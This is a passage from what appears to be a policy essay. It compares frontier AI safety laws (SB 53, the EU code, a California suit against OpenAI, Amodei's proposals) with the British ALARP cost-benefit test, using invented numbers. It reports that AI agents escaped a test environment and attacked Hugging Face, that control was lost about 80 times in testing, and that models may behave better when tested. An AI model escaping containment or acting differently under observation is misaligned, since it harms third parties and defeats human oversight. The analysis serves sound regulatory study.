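The code opens a company's judgement to more outside scrutiny than SB 53 does. Signatories must justify their conclusions to the EU's AI Office, which can question them. They must also use independent evaluators, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, unless they cannot appoint a qualified one or the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. The second exemption saves effort, as good practice does, but two designs may be less alike than they look,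 which is the problem Hitachi-GE met with Sizewell B's lifting rule. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

### California v OpenAI

In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, asked a court to judge a developer's safeguards after they had failed. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days.

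Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, the company has also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

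The complaint's title page cites two laws much older than frontier AI, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The attack may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although an attack might qualify under another part of the definition, for example if it caused more than $1 billion in damage.

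Nuisance law lets a California court weigh the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. OpenAI could argue that developers must test dangerous models without their usual protections to learn what they can do. The state's best answer is that OpenAI could have run the same tests with a stronger barrier and closer monitoring. The court would then make much the same comparison as in *Edwards*.

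The state must prove its case against OpenAI, whereas under *Davies* the burden of proof would fall on a British employer. Gaps in the evidence therefore help OpenAI, and Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI is also unlikely to face a jury like the one in *Grimshaw*, because in California judges, rather than juries, decide unfair competition claims and requests to abate a nuisance.

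### Amodei's proposals

Two weeks after California sued, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would apply before any harm occurred. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so the rules would cover his own company and its rivals. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, a limit on using AI to build more capable AI, and controls on the pace of the whole industry.

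The second proposal sets the standard by letting the government block a model's release or training if either presented "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

The phrase sets a maximum level of risk without giving a number, and it does not oblige a company to reduce a risk that is already below that level. Amodei had used a different test in June, under which a model would have to meet "high standards of safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The two tests could give different results for a model whose danger is modest but easy to reduce.

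Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than either phrase, because evidence about a new model is usually thin. If the government had to prove that the risk was unacceptable, it could lose for lack of a risk estimate, as OSHA did over benzene, whereas a developer that had to prove the risk acceptable would be kept from releasing the model by the same lack of evidence. Anthropic (2026) leaned towards putting the burden on developers in its June legislative proposal, which would require them to show how they had mitigated the main risks.

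Amodei also writes that courts should still make companies pay for harm when they fail to exercise "reasonable care", even if they obeyed the new law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees, but thinks even the practices Anthropic holds up as a model are "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic has adopted some measures without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research into stronger ones. Amodei says the public cannot rely on such voluntary measures, because a single company that refuses to adopt them could put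 everyone at risk.

The proposals are not yet a bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

### How far this repeats older American safety law

| Rule | Standard | Who judges first? | May cost count? | Who must prove what? | Who can challenge the result? |
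|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Publish a plan and follow it | The developer | The law is silent | The state must prove a breach | The Attorney General |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reasonable care | The developer | Yes | The state would have had to prove a lack of care | The Attorney General |
| Company frameworks (2025) | Risk acceptable to the company | Its leaders or committees | No stated rule | Staff must satisfy the company's leaders | The Attorney General, if the company departs from its plan |
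| EU Article 9 | Technically feasible reduction to an acceptable level | The provider | Not expressly | The provider must show compliance | National authorities, prompted by complaints |
| EU code of practice | Risk acceptable on the company's criteria | The developer | No stated rule | The developer must justify its decision | The AI Office |
| Amodei's proposal | No unacceptable risk | A government body | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
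| *California v OpenAI* | No public nuisance or unfair practice | The court | Yes, for nuisance | The state must prove its case | Either side can appeal |

American lawmakers have again avoided penalising companies under an open-ended standard. An official can easily check whether a developer published its framework and reported an incident on time, and the state has to prove any breach. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and courts mainly do so after something has gone wrong.

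For benzene and cotton dust, an agency decided how much safety was enough for whole industries. SB 53 and the RAISE Act depart sharply from this by leaving the decision to each developer. ALARP also leaves it to the dutyholder, but requires the dutyholder to defend it, which the American laws do not. A British dutyholder with a poor safety plan breaks the law even if it follows the plan perfectly. It must also match relevant good practice, whereas an American developer need only describe how it incorporates industry best practice.

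One practical argument for this arrangement is that, at OSHA's usual pace, a limit written for one generation of models could be obsolete before it took effect. Another is that published plans let officials see what the leading companies do before making any of it compulsory. But the arrangement also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because the state can enforce every promise it makes.

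The new laws also require a large AI developer to publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessment for each new model. It therefore cannot stop writing about risk, as Viscusi thought American carmakers had. But it still does not have to record why it rejected a safeguard, which is the part of an ALARP assessment that a victim's lawyer would most want to see.

Both state laws preserve existing rights to sue, so an injured person could still ask a jury to decide whether a missing precaution was worth its cost. The laws themselves are less secure, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

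## Delaying an AI release: the ALARP test applied to a frontier model

No frontier AI law uses the gross disproportion test, but researchers have suggested ALARP, or parts of it, for AI since at least 2024. They disagree about how much it could decide.

### Who has proposed it

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives ALARP a limited role. It starts with risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely a given amount of harm may be. A regulator could set two thresholds and require any risk between them to be ALARP, as in the British tolerability framework. The paper notes complaints that ALARP is vague and stifles innovation, and says another test could replace it between the thresholds.

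"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions but not settle them, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Companies would use them mainly to set capability thresholds, such as how much help a model may give with a biological weapon before it needs stronger safeguards. Companies can test a model's capabilities much more easily than they can estimate deaths.

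*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same three regions as one way to set the standard that a safety case must meet. As an example of an unacceptable risk, it gives a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10 million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed limit without ALARP. The developer must show that the chance of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, while the model is in use is below perhaps 0.1 per cent. Both figures are illustrations, but the second is 10,000 times the first for harm of roughly similar size.

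*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) examines a real but much simpler system, which looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Three of the paper's five authors are affiliated with HSE. In a test on 246 images, the system passed as sound 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 welds with gas holes. The researchers priced each outcome, from £350 for a human inspection to an average of £240,000 for a major failure.

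If defects of each kind are equally common and more than about 84.5 per cent of welds are sound, the cheapest policy is to let the system check every weld and send only suspected serious defects to an inspector. Below that threshold, it is cheapest for inspectors to examine every weld. The researchers calculate that further testing of the system would be worth at most £5,107 for every 100 welds with one type of defect. They treat the risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it leaves out gross disproportion. With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator might have to spend about £15,300 on further testing.

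Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* from the field of safety assurance, where engineers have used safety cases for decades. They complain that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. They favour ALARP for deciding when a developer may accept the remaining risk.

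### An invented decision

Suppose a company is ready to release a model. One more safeguard would delay the release and cost $300 million in total. It guards against an accident that would kill 10,000 people. The company values preventing a death at $10 million, so it counts the accident as a $100 billion loss. The company's regulator expects a disproportion factor of 10. All these numbers are invented.

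If Δp is the amount by which the safeguard reduces the probability of the accident, the company may leave it out only if

$300 million > 10 × Δp × $100 billion

The two sides are equal when Δp is 0.0003, so the company must add the safeguard if it cuts the probability by more than 3 in 10,000.

| Cut in probability | Value of the benefit | Most the company must spend | Cost as a multiple of the benefit | Must it add the safeguard? |
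|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | 3 | Yes |
| 3 in 10,000 | $30 million | $300 million | 10 | Borderline |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $10 million | 300 | No |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard in all three rows. The company has to add it at 1 in 1,000 only because of the disproportion factor.

The company needs to know both how likely the accident is and how much the safeguard reduces that likelihood. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, a safeguard that halves it lowers the probability by 5 in 10,000 and is compulsory, while one that cuts it by a fifth lowers the probability by 2 in 10,000 and is not compulsory.

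Under the full British framework, the company might never reach this calculation. If the model is in use for one year, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is five times HSE's guideline limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, as Haine proposed for Californian utilities, it would be 1 in 1 million, and even a 1 in 100,000 chance would exceed it. Above the limit, the company would have to make the model safer or cancel the release, whatever the cost.

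### Telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000

Past releases cannot show which of these estimates is right. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,000 per release, a company would need a record of about 3,000 similar releases without a disaster. For 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000. The industry has released far fewer frontier models, and each new one can do things that the last could not. Even the weld system, which correctly sorted all 60 test images of one defect, could miss nearly 5 per cent of such defects.

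Koessler and colleagues want companies to collect data on near misses, which are more common than disasters. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to about 80 incidents during testing. Suppose a released model escaped control 80 times in a year. The chance of disaster that year would be about 1 in 1,000 if one escape in 80,000 led to disaster, and 1 in 100,000 if one in 8 million did. Eighty escapes are too few to tell which rate is right, though they may reveal weaknesses that the company can fix.

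Experts can estimate the probability by dividing an attack into stages. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about five stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. This makes it harder for a company to steer the answer, but the errors multiply. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3. If all five errors point the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of 243. If they are independent, the typical error is a factor of about 12, so when the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in 830 to 1 in 120,000. Probabilities within that range lead to both verdicts in the table.

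Tests of what a model can do provide better evidence, at least for weaker models. If experts cannot get a model to perform an essential step of an attack, even after training it to do so, the danger is probably very small. However, Buhl and colleagues expect this argument to stop working as models become more capable. A developer would then have to show that a model capable of causing harm will not do so, and there is no established method for that. A model may also behave better in a test than it would in use.

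In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The explanation described the model's behaviour but included no probability of disaster.

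ALARP still gives an answer when the probability is unknown, because the dutyholder has to prove its case. Suppose the company's best estimate of Δp is 1 in 100,000, but it admits the true figure could be 100 times higher. Under HSE's approach to sensitivity analysis, its spending limit would rise from $10 million to $1 billion, and it would have to add the safeguard. If the estimate could be 1,000 times too low, the limit would be $10 billion. Greater uncertainty therefore requires the company to spend more, which gives it a good reason to investigate the danger. But the formula no longer helps it choose between safeguards, because almost all of them become compulsory. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty.

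### Missing good practice

British inspectors seldom face this problem because they can compare most workplaces with relevant good practice. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no settled industry standards that a developer could use to work out what its own system needs.

Company policies do not yet provide a common standard. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers look for similar dangers but respond to them differently. Some companies prohibit the release of a model that crosses a capability threshold, while others require particular safeguards. Many policies also lack a safety margin for errors in testing. The company in the example therefore could not defend itself by saying it had done what a careful developer normally does, and a regulator would struggle to show that the missing safeguard was standard.

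Late safety work, which Feakins and colleagues complain about, can also raise the cost of a safeguard. If a company considers safeguards only once its model is finished, every safeguard that takes time to build delays the release. The same safeguard might have caused no delay if engineers had started on it during training. Just as HSE asks whether a factory could do the work during planned maintenance, an AI regulator could ask why the developer had not started earlier.

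### How a race changes the cost

Suppose the $300 million consists of $60 million to build and test the safeguard, $40 million in interest and running costs while income is delayed, and $200 million lost when customers switch to a rival. A regulator could reasonably exclude the $200 million, because the rival gains most of what the company loses. The cost would then fall to $100 million, and the safeguard would be compulsory if it cut the probability by more than 1 in 10,000.

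If the regulator required the same safeguard from every developer at once, most of the $200 million cost would disappear. A company acting alone may therefore honestly conclude that a safeguard is too expensive, even though it would be affordable if every developer adopted it.

Anthropic's postponement of its next training run by at least six weeks, to January 2027, gives some reason to check claims that delay loses business. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work from teams that make its models more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on the news. A brief rise is weak evidence, and the delay did not affect any product already on sale, but investors evidently did not regard six weeks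 as a disaster. The final cost is unknown because Amodei may extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Rivals also affect how companies measure danger. Many developers estimate marginal risk, which is the risk that a new model adds to an existing level. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the existing level includes models that rivals are expected to release, each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers use different starting points, so the total danger could rise without anyone noticing. If ten companies each add a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, each is below a limit of 1 in 5,000, but together they create a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

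### Whether lost benefits count as a cost

A delay also affects people who would have used the model. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development partly because he expects "great benefits" from AI, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. HSE's checklist does not let a company count other people's costs, so the developer could not use users' lost time or income to argue against a delay.

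Lost lives are harder to exclude, because HSE does require a dutyholder to count any danger that a safety measure moves elsewhere. Suppose hospitals would have used the model to save 50 people during the delay, which is worth $500 million at $10 million a life. The result depends on where those lives enter the calculation:

| Treatment of the 50 lives | The safeguard is compulsory if it cuts the probability by more than |
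|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3 in 10,000 |
| Add them to the cost | 8 in 10,000 |
| Subtract them from the safety benefit | 53 in 10,000 |

The last figure is so high because the company subtracts the 50 lives lost to the delay before it multiplies the benefit by 10. If the safeguard cuts the probability by 1 in 1,000, it prevents an expected ten deaths, while the delay causes 50. The safeguard is then compulsory under the first two treatments but not the third.

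The third treatment is the most consistent if the 50 lives are real, since it gives every life the same weight. But the company should have to support its case with evidence about this model and this delay, not just a general claim that AI will cure diseases. It would also have to consider partial measures, as ONR expects of nuclear operators. Giving hospitals supervised early access might save most of the 50 people without a general release.

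Koessler and colleagues would count benefits when a regulator sets the limit on risk, rather than each time a company applies that limit. That would stop a developer from exaggerating the benefits of its own product, but someone would still have to estimate them. Maritime regulators have used company revenue as a measure of benefit, but this would work badly for AI because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than the AI's developer earns from it.

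### When the harm is extinction

The example has a worst case of 10,000 deaths, but some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. With a factor of 10, the $300 million safeguard becomes compulsory if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 4 in 10 billion. No test could detect a reduction that small.

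The $10 million figure is also meant for small risks to individuals, not to put a price on the loss of the whole population. If the company also counts everyone who might have lived in the future, the loss may have no upper bound.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a negligible chance of extinction makes the severity appear infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem because a developer may stop when the cost of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The formula does not support this, because if a safeguard's benefit is infinite, ten times that benefit is infinite too, and no cost can exceed it. The developer would have to adopt every safeguard that might help at all and could never justify a release.

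The calculation gives no answer if delay might also increase the chance of extinction, for example by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Both sides of the comparison would then include an infinite loss. ALARP can help only if people stop calculating and argue about what a particular safeguard would achieve, as ONR already does when it judges gross disproportion.

Some regulators deal with very large accidents by lowering the permitted probability faster than the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite divides the permitted probability by 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths, so an accident that kills 10,000 people may have a yearly chance of at most 1 in 100 billion. The rule reflects a strong aversion to disaster without putting a price on it, but no AI developer could show that its model met such a limit.

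### The alternatives

#### An upper limit with ALARP beneath it

An upper limit on risk, as in the British framework, would rule out terrible risks however much it cost to remedy them. Below that limit, ALARP would still require cheap safeguards. This combination suits AI better than ALARP alone, because regulators could apply the limit to extinction and other extreme harms without putting a price on them.

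Choosing the limit would be difficult. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits Koessler and colleagues found in other industries range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Translating the limit into capability thresholds, as they propose, makes it easier to check, but the translation depends on the unreliable estimates it is meant to avoid.

#### Fixed limits alone

Supporters of fixed limits argue, with good reason, that after spending heavily on a model, a company will be tempted to convince itself that the risk is acceptable. A limit set in advance makes that harder, and the company cannot justify exceeding it by citing the cost of losing customers to a rival. In American aviation, for example, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight hour.

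The company can still produce a low estimate of the risk, and Koessler and colleagues accept that the regulator may have to make its own estimate. As with cotton dust, a company that met the limit could also ignore a cheap safeguard.

Companies can also easily remove limits they set for themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the February 2026 rewrite replaced firm barriers to release with Anthropic's own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks, though he credits the company for saying so openly. If he is right, the new test is weaker than ALARP, which could require another safeguard even when the benefits exceed the risks.

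#### Good practice set by a regulator

A regulator could instead publish a list of required tests and safeguards. Outsiders could read it, developers would know what to do, and inspectors could treat every company alike. It would also largely solve the racing problem, since a company would not lose customers by adopting a safeguard that its rivals must adopt too. American employers' complaints about fair notice would be much weaker.

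The main objection is that nobody yet knows what belongs on the list. Buhl and colleagues warn that rules could lock in poor methods and give developers no reason to look for better ones. Developers also know more about their models than regulators do. Clymer and colleagues would turn safety cases into firm standards where appropriate, but Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case should change throughout a system's life.

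Buhl and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise in which regulators would use safety cases for the most capable models, see which methods worked, and make those methods compulsory for later models of similar capability. Relevant good practice develops in a similar way in Britain. This approach could also repeat the ratchet that Fingleton describes in nuclear power, unless someone checks whether each requirement is still worth its cost.

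#### A precautionary rule

Under a precautionary rule, a company could not release a dangerous model until it had good evidence that the risk was acceptable. Supporters argue that a company can release a safe model later if it delays unnecessarily, but may not be able to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Better evidence may also emerge during the delay. Buhl and colleagues take this view of sufficiently advanced systems, and HSE already takes a similar approach where the science is too uncertain.

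Without a definition of good evidence, the rule becomes a permanent ban. It also assumes that waiting is fairly safe. Amodei disputes this, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His argument is stronger against a long pause by one country than against a delay of several weeks to finish a known safeguard.

### Can an open duty keep up with AI?

Speed is probably the best argument for ALARP, as it was for refineries. At OSHA's usual pace, developers could release several generations of models before a new rule took effect. Under an open duty, if researchers found a better way to detect dangerous behaviour, an inspector could immediately ask every developer why it was not using that method.

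A regulator could also change a written list quickly if the legislature allowed it, so an open duty has an advantage only over slow rulemaking. An open duty also adapts only if somebody competent enforces it. Buhl and colleagues point out that reviewing a safety case takes more work and judgement than checking compliance with a rule. They think the approach suits AI because only a few large companies build frontier models. California similarly had only 14 refineries to oversee, but the state's inspectors still missed the problems at Richmond.

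Companies have begun to arrange some review themselves. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports. An outside reviewer could ask why the company had left out a safeguard and expose a weak answer. Under ALARP, a regulator could also require the company to add the safeguard.
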